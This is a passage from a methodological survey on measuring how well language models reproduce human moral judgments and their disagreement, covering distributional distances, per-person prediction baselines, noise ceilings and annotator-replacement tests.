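The methods in the moral-scenario study differed in the question asked as well as the form of the answer. Repeated sampling asked the model how ethical the scenario was, while the prompts for stated proportions and for the standard deviation asked it to imagine a sample of human participants and estimate their answers. Repeated sampling therefore measures the variety of the model's own answers, and the other two methods measure its knowledge of human disagreement. These can differ widely, just as a person with a firm view on the death penalty may know how divided the country is.

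The researchers' second dataset, on family values, shows that the type of question is only part of the explanation. Its repeated prompt told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant, so every method asked about other people's answers, but repeated sampling still did worst. For answers pooled over 32 countries, GPT-4.1's total variation was 0.52 with repeated sampling and 0.13 with stated proportions. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was 0.55 with repeated sampling, 0.37 with persona prompts and 0.24 with stated proportions. A model can apparently state roughly how answers are distributed and yet fail to vary its answers when responding as one person at a time.

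*Sample What You Say* (2026) tested this more directly by putting the correct percentages in the prompt and asking models to draw answers from them. On one set of opinion questions, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, still missed the stated percentages by a median of 0.10 in excess total variation, a version of total variation. The even smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B missed them by 0.26, which training on the task reduced to 0.03. Lack of knowledge can't explain the errors before training, because the prompt contained the correct percentages.

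Liu and colleagues found a similar split when they compared three open models' stated percentages on the World Values Survey with the probabilities with which the models answer. The stated percentages were closer to human distributions, but on 37% of questions the option with the highest percentage was not the answer the model would actually give. The two were about equally good at identifying the most common human answer. The stated percentages were closer because of their spread, since the answer probabilities were far too concentrated on one or two options. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model can score well with a distribution whose most likely answer it would never give.

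On the nine tasks in *BehaviorBench* (2026) that compare distributions, most general-purpose models did better when they stated a distribution than when researchers sampled their answers. Extra training can reverse this pattern. Centaur, which was trained on individual people's responses from psychology experiments, ranked second when sampled and last when stating proportions. Training on individual responses may explain why it became better at producing varied answers but not at stating their distribution.

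The right method depends on the research question. A psychologist who wants to forecast how participants will split should ask the model for an estimate. Someone studying the advice that chatbot users receive should sample the model's own answers, because users see those and not its estimates of public opinion. As models develop, their own answers could become less varied even while their estimates of human disagreement improve. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from most companies sided more consistently with the moral rule on ambiguous dilemmas than older ones did.

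Even GPT-5 predicts only moderately well how much people disagree. Its estimates of the standard deviation correlated with the real ones across scenarios at 0.53, compared with 0.32 for GPT-3.5, so it often misjudges which scenarios divide people most. Predicting a typical spread for every scenario can partly mask this weakness. The bell-curve method was also less accurate on the researchers' newly written scenarios, with an average earth mover's distance of 0.91 points, compared with 0.65 on the older ones.

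When GPT-5 was more confident in its own rating of a scenario, the proportions it gave tended to be closer to the human ones (r = −0.39 between confidence and total variation distance). Its confidence did not predict the error in its single ratings. GPT-3.5's proportions tended to be further from the human ones when it was more confident (r = 0.28).

### Why small human samples inflate the distance

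Suppose a population is evenly divided over an act, and a model correctly predicts this. If researchers ask ten people, they will get exactly five on each side only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the model will appear to be wrong. Across all possible samples, the predicted and observed proportions differ by 0.12 on average. Because a distance can't be negative, errors in opposite directions don't cancel, and averaging over more scenarios doesn't remove the bias.

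Rennard and Xypolopoulos give a formula for the total variation that a perfect model would score, on average, against a sample of n people:

expected TV ≈ ½ · √(2 / πn) · Σ√(pₖ(1 − pₖ))

With four equally popular options, a perfect model would score about 0.15 against 20 people and 0.07 against 100. Halving this bias takes four times as many people. If the shares in scenario B were those of a whole population, a perfect model would score about 0.27 against 10 people and 0.09 against 100.

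This bias makes small groups look harder to simulate than large ones. Rennard and Xypolopoulos note that a large American opinion survey may include only about thirty Black Republicans. A model equally accurate for every group would score worse on that group than on the whole sample, and a careless reader could mistake the difference for prejudice or ignorance in the model.

The model's distribution also adds noise if it is estimated from samples. Russo and colleagues had an average of 32 human and 32 model answers per dilemma. Two random samples of 32 from the same population would differ by about 0.08 on average across the study's mix of dilemmas. Noise of this size adds little to an already large gap, so it can't explain most of the 0.25.

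The most successful method gave the model moral values that people often cite for the topic of the dilemma, such as honesty or autonomy. It reduced the average gap between model and human responses from 0.22 to 0.08, which is about as low as samples of this size allow. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap fell to 0.05. This is surprisingly low, because even if a model matched the human share exactly, a sample of 32 independent answers would still miss it by about 0.07 near an even split. Either those dilemmas had more comments than average, or the model's answers varied less than independent draws would. The values came from comments in the same dataset, so the method still needs testing on new dilemmas.

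Researchers deal with the bias in several ways. Some split the participants into random halves and measure the distance between the halves. This distance is about twice the bias for the full sample, because each half has fewer people and both halves are noisy. Others pool the human and model answers, divide the pool at random many times, and subtract the average distance between the parts from the measured distance, as *UnpredictaBench* does with 999 divisions. Subtraction corrects too much when the model's real error is large, because noise then adds little to the distance.

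A third technique, the bootstrap, shows the uncertainty but doesn't remove the bias. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which had only 15 respondents in some groups, drew 1,000 new samples from each group's answers and recalculated the distance each time. The range of results shows how unstable a score is. But each new sample adds its own noise, so the recalculated distances also tend to be too high.

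The number of options also affects the noise. The study of German parliamentary debates compared how people and models labelled politicians' statements about migration. With detailed labels, the total variation distance was 0.45 between two groups of human labellers and 0.49 between a set of models and the humans, so the models seemed almost as close to people as people were to one another. With broader labels, the distance between the human groups fell to 0.19, while the distance between the models and the humans fell only to 0.32. Noise in the detailed labels had hidden most of the difference between the models and the human labellers.

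## Predicting each participant's own answer

A model can reproduce the spread of answers to a scenario and still be wrong about every individual, so per-participant prediction checks the model against each person's answers separately. The researcher describes a participant to the model, asks how that person would answer each scenario, and compares the predictions with the person's real answers. The description may be a few demographic facts, a record of earlier answers or the transcript of an interview.

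Scoring the predictions is difficult because any predictor that is right about people in general does well on the most obvious metrics.

### The item-mean baseline

Researchers usually report the average absolute error over all predictions, or the correlation between predictions and answers. Both can look good even if the predictor ignores who is answering. In the invented table of ten people, for example, the item-mean baseline predicts the human means for everyone, −3.5 for scenario A, −1.1 for B and 3.2 for C.

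For comparison, an imaginary model can tell people apart. On scenario B, where people split into two groups, this model predicts −3 for persons 1 to 6 and +2 for persons 7 to 10, and is never off by more than a point. Its predictions on the other two scenarios are too mild, at −1 for everybody on A and +1 for everybody on C.

| | Average absolute error | Correlation over all 30 answers |
|---|---|---|
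| Item-mean baseline | 1.24 | 0.86 |
| Imaginary model | 1.73 | 0.83 |

The baseline does better on both scores, although it can't distinguish one person from another. Its correlation is high because the ratings differ much more between scenarios than between people. Everyone condemns A and approves of C. Calculating a separate correlation for each person across the three scenarios doesn't help, because the baseline's correlations still range from 0.77 to 1.00. The correlation is 0.85 even for person 10, who rated scenario B at +3 when the average was −1.1.

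Real data show the same thing. For 1,567 participants in one of the datasets that Ahn and colleagues analysed, a model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.350 with each person's answers across questions. The other participants' average answers had a correlation of 0.415 with that person's answers.

An average error can also hide poor predictions for unusual people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 and three other older models fill in a personality questionnaire as specific Facebook users, based on those users' posts. The models were more accurate for people who scored near the middle of a trait. For people at the extremes, they often gave central values, or were accurate at one end of the trait and inaccurate at the other.

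### The shuffle test

A shuffle test shows whether a score depends on matching predictions to the right person. The researcher gives each participant's predictions to a different participant, then recalculates the score. Shuffling doesn't change the means or distributions of the predictions, so a score that doesn't drop isn't evidence that the model can tell people apart.

When the researcher swaps predictions between participants, the hypothetical model's average error on scenario B rises from 0.5 to about 2.7. The item-mean baseline's error stays at 1.24 because it predicts the same answer for every participant.

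In a stricter version, the researcher swaps predictions only between similar people, such as respondents from the same country. Any drop in the score must then come from information more specific than the country.

### Removing the item mean

Researchers can also choose a score that a model cannot raise by predicting the item mean. One option is to correlate predictions with answers across people within each scenario, then average the correlations over scenarios. The imaginary model's correlation is 0.96 on scenario B. Its correlation is undefined on A and C, because it gives everybody the same rating there and a correlation requires predictions that vary.

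De-meaned R² combines all scenarios in one number. Let z be person p's answer to scenario i, ẑ the model's prediction of it, and z̄ᵢ the human mean for that scenario. The researcher subtracts the human mean from both,

d = z − z̄ᵢ and d̂ = ẑ − z̄ᵢ

then correlates d with d̂ over all pairs of person and scenario, and squares the result. On scenario B, person 10's own deviation is 3 − (−1.1) = 4.1, and the imaginary model's prediction deviates by 2 − (−1.1) = 3.1. The item-mean baseline's deviations are all zero, so it earns nothing.

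The imaginary model's de-meaned R² is only about 29%, even though it puts everyone in the right camp, because subtracting the *human* mean leaves the model's own errors about the means in its deviations. On scenario A, all its predictions are 2.5 points too high, which adds variation unrelated to any difference between people. Subtracting the model's average prediction for each scenario instead raises the score to 81%. The usual form of de-meaned R² therefore penalizes a model for errors about averages as well as errors about how individuals differ. The choice matters less in Ahn and colleagues' main dataset, where they report 4.44% with human means and 5.70% with the model's own.

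Squaring the correlation makes weak relationships look weaker, so a correlation of 0.21 becomes 4.4%. Like any correlation, the score also doesn't measure whether the predicted deviations are the right size.

Verdicts have no mean to subtract, so a researcher can instead score only the cases where a person departs from the consensus, as *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) does when simulating individual evaluators' preference judgments. A model that always follows the consensus scores zero on these cases. With two options, however, a model that always opposes the consensus scores 100%, so a second measure is necessary. It takes how often the model departs from the consensus when the person does and subtracts how often it departs when the person doesn't, so a model that always opposes the consensus scores zero. The simulated evaluators departed from the consensus more often when the real person did, but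 their overall accuracy was only about as good as always guessing each person's most frequent label.

### Results from four datasets

In August 2026, Ahn and colleagues applied these tests to four public datasets of human answers and model predictions. Most of the questions come from political surveys and from studies of personality, economic preferences and other social science topics, and are not moral questions.

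| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy | Model's de-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES (American election survey) | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Socrates, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

An accuracy of 100 means exact agreement. The definition of accuracy varies between datasets, so only the two accuracies in the same row are comparable. The baseline has the higher accuracy on all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points.

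The models did use the descriptions a little. When the researchers reassigned the Megastudy predictions to other participants 10,000 times, de-meaned R² fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%. The score also rose with longer descriptions, from 0.10% with no description to 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with a full record of the person's earlier survey answers. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other newer models did not improve on this, scoring between 2.19% and 3.44%.

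The comparison with the baseline is not quite fair, because the baseline uses other people's answers to the same question, which the model does not receive. A new scenario has no human answers to average, so a model could still be the best predictor available. The result shows only that an accuracy of 76 out of 100 is no evidence that a model can tell people apart.

A simple regression gives some idea of how much information the survey records contain. It was trained on the same records and other participants' answers to each question, and it reached 9.0% in the Megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500. Because the regression, like the baseline, could use other participants' answers, these results don't prove that a language model could have extracted that much from the records alone.

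### How much of the miss is noise

People do not always repeat their own answers, so nobody could predict every deviation. Suppose each deviation is the sum of a stable part and noise, and the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on another. If the same people answer the same questions twice, the correlation between their two sets of deviations is then

stable variance / (stable variance + noise variance)

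This is also the highest de-meaned R² any predictor could reach, because even a predictor that got the stable part exactly right could not predict any of the noise.

Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered 49 questions a second time, typically about four weeks later, and the correlation between the two rounds was 0.612. So 61.2% of the variance in their deviations was stable and 38.8% was noise.

The model explained 5.3% of the variance, about a twelfth of the stable part. It missed the other 56 percentage points of stable variance, which were predictable in principle because they were not noise.

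A person's own earlier answer, used as a prediction, would have a de-meaned R² of 0.612², or about 37%, which is below the ceiling because the earlier answer is also noisy. Researchers sometimes divide a model's accuracy by people's accuracy at reproducing their own answers, which can make the model look far better than de-meaned R² does. In Twin-2K-500, the model reached 89.0% of people's retest accuracy, but the item-mean baseline reached 92.6%.

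The stable part has two components. The first, worth 6.4 of the 61.2 points, came from some people giving higher answers than others on nearly every question, as a harsh judge would on a set of moral scenarios. The other 54.8 points, which Ahn and colleagues call the person-by-item signal, came from people's reactions to particular questions. The model recovered about a third of the first component and a tenth of the second.

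Recovery also depended on the topic. On ten questions about which policies people support, the model recovered 13.4 points of person-by-item signal. On 29 questions outside that task, it recovered only 0.4 points, although people's answers contained about as much of this signal in both sets. Moral opinions may be more like policy views than like answers to the other questions, in which case the overall figures could understate how much signal the model would recover on moral scenarios.

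Fine-tuning on human answers made the predictions more varied but less accurate about individuals, so measuring only the spread would have made it look like an improvement. For GPT-4.1 in the Megastudy, fine-tuning widened the typical spread of predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, while the recovered person-by-item signal fell from 4.31 to 1.71 points. The correlation between the model's averages and the human means also fell, from 0.77 to 0.59.

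### Family values in 32 countries

The largest test on moral attitudes is the persona experiment by Dillion and colleagues, in which Llama 3.3 70B used respondents' demographic descriptions to predict their answers to 36 questions about family values. Across 547,419 predictions, the correlation with the real answers was 0.28 and the mean squared error was 1.84.

They did not subtract item means first, so the 0.28 includes whatever the model got right about differences between questions and between countries. The paper reports no item-mean baseline, but its slopes, correlations and errors allow a rough estimate of how simple predictors would have done:

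| Predictor | Correlation with individual answers | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with personas (reported) | 0.28 | 1.84 |
| Overall average, for every question and person | None | About 1.6 |
| Human mean for each question | About 0.38 | About 1.3 |
| Human mean for each question in each country | About 0.51 | About 1.15 |

By this estimate, giving the same number every time would have produced a lower squared error than the personas did.

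The model may have reached 0.28 with very little information about individuals. When the researchers asked Llama directly for each country's average answers, its estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.50. Giving every respondent the estimate for their country would have produced a correlation of about 0.50 × 0.51, or 0.26. The persona prompts may have captured country differences less well than the direct question did, in which case individual differences would account for more of the 0.28. De-meaned R², or a shuffle within each country, would show whether they do.

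### Interviews and dilemmas

In the closest test on dilemmas, richer descriptions of the participants did not improve predictions of their answers. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), an AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each on topics such as their fears, values and compromises. The participants then answered 25 short dilemmas, and GPT-5 predicted their answers from the transcripts.

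| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full interview | 0.400 |
| Ten main questions and answers only | 0.395 |
| Interviewer's summary | 0.388 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.392 |
| Most common answer among the other participants | 0.407 |

Random guessing would score about 0.25. Predicting the most common answer is the equivalent of the item-mean baseline here, and no version of the interview beat it. The sample is small, but the confidence intervals rule out a gain from the interview of more than about three percentage points. The dilemmas include variants of the trolley problem and questions about fair division, but also some about patience or handling emotions, so not all are strictly moral.

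The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 search the interview transcripts for the cause of GPT-5's errors. For 85% of the errors on the multiple-choice dilemmas, Claude found nothing in the interview that pointed to the person's choice over the alternatives. In a separate check, Claude read the transcripts without seeing any answers and noted which option the evidence supported. Where it found relevant evidence, that option matched the person's real choice 35% of the time, while guessing the most common answer was right 48% of the time. People had described their general values, which rarely determine what someone will choose in a particular trade-off.

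Participants were not very consistent either. In each of five pairs, two questions posed the same trade-off in different forms, and people took the same side in only 33% of pairs. This figure is lowered by some options having no counterpart in the other question. Still, answers that depend so much on wording would be hard to predict from any description of a person.

### Learning from a person's own choices

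Past decisions of the same kind are more informative than an interview, although language models have not always used them. In the kidney experiment in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, each of 132 people judged a different set of randomly generated patients, so there were no item means to use as a baseline. The baseline is instead the model's accuracy without any examples of the person's choices.

When they had to pick one of the two patients, eight language models from 2024 and 2025 predicted the person's choice correctly 54% to 64% of the time without examples, and 51% to 64% of the time after seeing 20 of that person's choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by about six points, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 got worse. A decision tree fitted to the same 20 choices reached 77%, and a small neural network reached 82%. Unlike the interview transcripts, the choices therefore contained plenty of information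 about the person, but the language models failed to use it.

Other research also suggests that individual moral differences are learnable. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found that small networks trained on one participant's kidney-allocation choices predicted that participant better than GPT-2 fine-tuned on everyone's choices. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so this is not evidence about current language models. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) predicted which moral values individual annotators would see in tweets. Adding a component for each annotator improved the predictions, most of all for purity.

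### How often people change their moral choices

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how consistently people repeat their own moral choices. In the larger of two studies, 82 people chose between pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, in varying order. The researchers defined stability as the share of times a person chose the patient they chose more often.

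Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise with 404 people and found that participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed their answers more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. Prediction was also harder for people whose answers were less stable. With one kind of personal network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

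Some of this instability is systematic. Some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, which could reflect fatigue or a clearer view of what matters. A real change of mind lowers the retest correlation just as carelessness does, so a ceiling based on retests depends on how much time passes between tests.

Moral judgments other than kidney choices also change when people are asked again. Boerstler and colleagues cite a study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8% to 20% of participants reversed their judgment about sacrificing some people to save others. *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), a summary of that research, reports that retest correlations for such dilemmas were not unusually high or low compared with those for other measures of moral judgment.

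Stability sets a limit on accuracy, since even a predictor that always named a person's usual choice would be wrong whenever the person departed from it. The kidney data show how much room this leaves above the majority choice:

| Pair of patients | Share of answers for the majority choice | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three uncontroversial pairs | 99.2% to 99.7% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| First controversial pair | 63.2% | 85.8% |
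| Second controversial pair | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Third controversial pair | 71.9% | 87.9% |

On the uncontroversial pairs, no prediction can be more accurate than always naming the majority choice, so a test of only these pairs can't show whether a model can tell people apart. On the controversial pairs, information about the person could add between 16 and 34 percentage points of accuracy. These limits are slightly too high, because someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would still show an average stability of about 59%. A single earlier answer also predicts a person's next answer less well than their usual choice does. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time gives the same answer on two occasions only about 76% of the time.

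## How much agreement human data allow

Human means and majority labels come from a limited number of people, so they contain chance error. Even a perfect model wouldn't match them exactly. The noise ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach, given how unreliable the human data are.

A model's raw agreement score is hard to interpret unless we know how often people agree with one another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compared language models with human annotators on ten labeling tasks. When naming the relationship between two words, GPT-4o matched the majority label 38% of the time. It still passed the test for replacing an annotator, because the annotators agreed with one another only 33% of the time. Mistral-7B failed the test on labeling opinions in restaurant reviews, even though it matched 78% of the labels, because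 the annotators agreed 86% of the time.

### The reliability of human means

Suppose each scenario has a true mean, the average rating of the whole population. Let T be the variance of the true means across scenarios, V the variance of individual ratings within a scenario, and n the number of raters. Then

reliability = T / (T + V/n)

The term V/n is the chance error in a human mean, and it shrinks as more people rate the scenario. A model that knew every true mean would correlate with the sample means at

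noise ceiling = √reliability

The ceiling on a model's correlation with the sample means is the square root of their reliability, because the covariance between the true means and the sample means is T, and dividing T by their standard deviations, √T and √(T + V/n), gives that square root. With a reliability of 0.64, the ceiling is 0.80. The means from two such human samples would correlate at only 0.64, since both contain error. A model can therefore correlate better with a human sample than a second human sample does.

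Researchers who have the individual ratings usually split the raters into random halves and correlate the two sets of means. If that correlation is r, the reliability of the full sample is 2r/(1 + r), which is higher because the full sample has twice as many raters.

Published means and standard deviations are enough for an estimate. About 187 people rated each scenario in the data of Schröder and colleagues. Among the 16 good acts, the human means have a variance of 0.099. The ratings of each act have an average variance of 1.98, so V/n is about 0.011. Subtracting this from 0.099 leaves a T of 0.088 and a reliability of 0.89. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

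| Scenarios | Reliability | Noise ceiling | GPT-4o-mini's r | Reliability if only 20 people had rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 originals | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 16 good acts | 0.89 | 0.94 | −0.09 | 0.47 |
| 14 bad acts | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 30 reworded | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.87 |

Noise in the human means therefore doesn't explain the weak correlations within the good and bad acts. The true reliabilities are probably a little higher, because V includes differences in how harsh people are overall. Those differences move all the means up or down together, which leaves a correlation unchanged.

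The last column shows why a single reliability for the whole set can mislead. With 20 raters, that reliability would still be 0.99, even though about half the variance within each cluster, good acts and bad acts, would be noise. The distance between the two clusters inflates reliability as it inflates r.

The mean human ratings of the reworded scenarios are also reliable, which bears on the dispute over whether those scenarios were too confusing. Dillion and colleagues point out that a human mean is less precise when people's answers are more dispersed, but with 187 raters the typical chance error is only about 0.16 points, while GPT-4o-mini missed these means by 2.78 points on average. Reliability doesn't show that people understood the sentences, because if most participants misread a sentence in the same way, its mean would be just as reliable.

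### Correcting a correlation for noise

Noise pulls correlations toward zero, which statisticians call attenuation. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of both reliabilities:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of human means × reliability of model ratings)

For the 14 bad acts, GPT-4o-mini's averages over ten replies have a reliability of about 0.95, and the correction raises r from 0.56 to 0.60. For the good acts, the averages' reliability is only about 0.57, almost entirely because of one stray reply about the person who gave away a coat. The correction changes r from −0.09 to −0.13 for these acts, so noise in the model's replies doesn't explain the lack of a strong positive relationship.

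The correction widens the confidence interval as it raises the correlation, so the upper limit of the 95% interval for the bad acts, already 0.05 to 0.84, would rise to 0.90. It can also produce impossible values. An observed r of 0.75 and an estimated human reliability of 0.5 give a corrected r of 1.06, even if the model's ratings contain no noise. The correction also overcorrects if the reliability comes from a narrower set of scenarios than the correlation does. Correcting for the model's noise is hard to justify when researchers plan to use single replies, because their data will contain that noise.

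### Two halves of the same human sample

Absolute error also needs a human reference. For the 144 scenarios of Dillion and colleagues, that reference is 0.23 points, the average difference between the means of two random halves of the participants. The researchers repeated the split 1,000 times, and the difference was significantly greater than zero every time.

In the same test, all four models' absolute errors were significantly greater than zero. That result was nearly inevitable, because an absolute difference can't be negative, so the average is above zero unless the two sets of means are identical. Dillion and colleagues conclude that such a result shows only that the ratings are not identical, and is not by itself evidence of a misalignment that matters in practice.

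They are right about the test, but the models' errors are much larger than the difference between the halves. The paper reports squared errors for the models, so comparing them with the average difference of 0.23 between the halves requires converting that figure to a root mean square. If the differences follow a bell curve, the result is about 0.29. A perfect model's error against the full sample would be about half of that, as with distributional distances.

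| Compared with the human means | Root mean squared error, in scale points |
|---|---|
| Perfect model | about 0.14 |
| One half of the participants against the other | about 0.29 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.39 |

Noise in the human means accounts for only about 2% of GPT-5's mean squared error and 4% of Qwen's.

### Labels from three or five people

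If 60% of a population would call an act wrong, a label from three people misses that majority view about 35% of the time, as calculated earlier. With five people, the label comes out as "not wrong" if at most two of the five say "wrong", which has a probability of

0.4⁵ + 5 · 0.6 · 0.4⁴ + 10 · 0.6² · 0.4³ = 0.01 + 0.08 + 0.23 = 0.32

The table gives the chance of a mismatch for other cases:

| Population share holding the majority view | 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 25 annotators |
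|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 43% | 41% | 31% |
| 60% | 35% | 32% | 15% |
| 70% | 22% | 16% | 2% |
| 80% | 10% | 6% | under 1% |
| 90% | 3% | 1% | under 1% |

On a test consisting only of 60–40 dilemmas with five annotators each, a model that always gave the population's majority view would have an expected accuracy of only 68%. A much higher score would suggest that the labels were in the model's training data. Going from three annotators to five helps little when opinion is closely divided.

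### The best attainable score on Scruples

Researchers don't know the population shares for real dilemmas, but they can estimate the ceiling from the votes. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) does this for two collections of moral judgments. The first has 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters chose among five verdicts: the author is wrong, the other person is, everybody is, nobody is, or more information is needed. Half of the anecdotes have eight votes or fewer. The second has 10,000 pairs of short actions, and five paid annotators chose the less ethical action in each pair.

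The ceiling is the score an oracle would get if it knew what share of the community would choose each verdict, but not how the particular voters voted. In one anecdote, the writer closed the door in a salesperson's face, and all seven voters blamed the salesperson. The community may still be divided, since seven voters would all blame the salesperson 21% of the time even if only 80% of the community did. Lourie and colleagues therefore first estimated how votes tend to divide across the whole collection. They combined that pattern with each anecdote's votes to get a range of plausible community shares, then averaged the oracle's score over that range.

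They report macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones:

| | Anecdotes | Pairs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated best attainable score | 0.707 | 0.846 |
| People | 0.490 | 0.804 |
| Best model in 2020 | 0.305 | 0.783 |

The models are now outdated, but the gap between the first two rows is still informative. People score below the oracle, which gives the community's most common verdict, because they each give their own. A model that scored 0.60 on the anecdotes would outperform people but still fall well short of what is attainable.

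In simulations of data like the anecdotes, the estimated ceiling differed from the true one by 0.6%, and with three annotators per item it differed by 3.1%. The method assumes that people vote independently. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to each post to make independence more likely, but commenters may still have read one another's verdicts. If they copied one another, opinion would look more united than it is and the ceiling would be too high. The oracle names the most common verdict, which doesn't maximize macro-F1, so 0.707 isn't a strict limit.

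A similar calculation, based on how often pairs of annotators agreed, gives a rough ceiling for the 500 ETHICS items of Machidon and colleagues. If the share of people who would choose a given label varies across items according to a symmetric beta distribution, a standard curve for proportions, a perfect model would match about 94% of the majority labels. The leading models match 88% to 89%, so they are closer to the limit than a comparison with 100% would suggest.

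### Comparing the model with one person at a time

Another approach is to compare the model with a typical annotator. Scoring both against the majority label favours the annotators, because each one's own vote helps decide the label. In Machidon and colleagues' data, the average annotator matched the majority label about 94% of the time, compared with 88.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Measuring the model's agreement with individual annotators avoids this problem, but the published totals aren't detailed enough to show whether Claude does as well as an annotator. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.1% of the time, while Claude's average agreement with an annotator could be anywhere from 83%, if all its errors were on unanimous items, to 90%, if they were all on contested ones.

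The alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues makes the comparison item by item:

1. The researcher leaves out one annotator and measures how well that person's answer to each item matches the remaining annotators' answers. The model's answer gets a score in the same way.
2. The researcher counts how often the model's score is at least as good as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as good as the model's. Ties count for both.
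3. A significance test checks whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin. The margin, which reflects the lower cost of using a model, is 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts.
4. The researcher repeats this for every annotator, with a correction for running many tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. They also prove that the best strategy is to give the majority label or, for ratings, the mean. In Scenario B from the invented table, a model that answers −1 would beat all ten participants, even though none of them gave that answer, because it is closer to the other nine people, by root mean squared error, than each participant is. Passing the test therefore shows that a model is a good source of typical answers, but not that it answers like a person.

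None of the ten tasks involved moral dilemmas. The test also requires each annotator to judge many items, which rules out most forum data. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *AltRA-Test* and included data from Scruples. They draw three human answers to each item, replace one at random with the model's, and check whether agreement among the three falls. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

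| Panel on Scruples | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Three people | 0.38 |
| Two people and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.45 |
| Two people and Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.44 |
| Two people and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.43 |
| Two people and GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.39 |
| Two people and GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.35 |
| Two people and Gemma 3 12B | 0.27 |

The test allows disagreement to grow by a tenth, so agreement here may fall to about 0.32. To pass, the data must rule out a larger fall. Agreement is below that limit for Gemma's panel and for the panels of the other five open models tested.

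The Gemini models raised agreement, probably because they give the common verdict more consistently than a typical person does. This consistency is useful for producing one label per item, but it hides disagreement. When Omar and colleagues simulated a large and a small group of annotators with different views, a model that followed the large group usually passed the test, while one that followed the small group rarely passed when the large group dominated. For studies of disagreement, they propose testing each group separately or failing a model that raises agreement too much. They also advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when agreement is below about 0.1.

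*Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) treated each language model as one more annotator in three collections of texts labelled for moral values such as care, fairness and loyalty. It used a statistical model to estimate every annotator's error rates instead of taking the majority label as the truth. The language models typically ranked among the best 25% of annotators. But the task was to recognize which values a text expresses, which is different from judging whether an act is wrong.

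### How many people a model is worth

A model may do better than one person but worse than the average of several. Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, measured this with the "number needed to beat", the smallest number of people whose average rating outperforms the model's. He took published ratings of English words as the standard and recruited new participants to rate the same words. He averaged the ratings of random groups of one or more people and checked how large a group had to be for its average to correlate with the standard better than GPT-4's ratings did.

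By Spearman's coefficient, a group needed two people to outperform GPT-4 at judging how related two uses of a word are, three for how concrete a word is, and 11 for how positive it is. For how much a word sounds like its meaning, it needed five or eight, depending on the statistical test. By Pearson's r instead, GPT-4 was no better than the average individual on relatedness, while no group that Trott tested outperformed it on positivity.

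Dillion and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate, based on squared error, of how many people's moral ratings must be averaged to match a model's accuracy. Ratings of their scenarios had a variance of about 1.8, so the average of k people's ratings should have a mean squared error of about 1.8/k. With the noise in the human means subtracted, GPT-3.5's rating is about as accurate as one person's, GPT-5's is about as accurate as the average of two people's, and Qwen-3-32B's is as accurate as the average of between three and four people's.

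How many people a model is worth depends heavily on the metric. On Schröder and colleagues' 30 original scenarios, GPT-4o-mini is worth between two and three people by squared error, but up to about 18 by Pearson's r. The second figure is large mostly because of the gap between the good and bad acts. A predictor that distinguishes only good acts from bad ones would be worth about 20 people by the same calculation.

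## Why different metrics give different answers about the same model

Two metrics can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders, even on the same scenarios and the same human answers.

### Six scenarios, two models

In this invented example, people judge six acts as "wrong" or "not wrong", and each model judges every act many times. Each number is the share of answers that were "wrong" rather than "not wrong".

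| Scenario | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Model A always gives the same verdict on an act, while Model B's verdicts vary from one reply to the next, much as people's vary from one person to the next.

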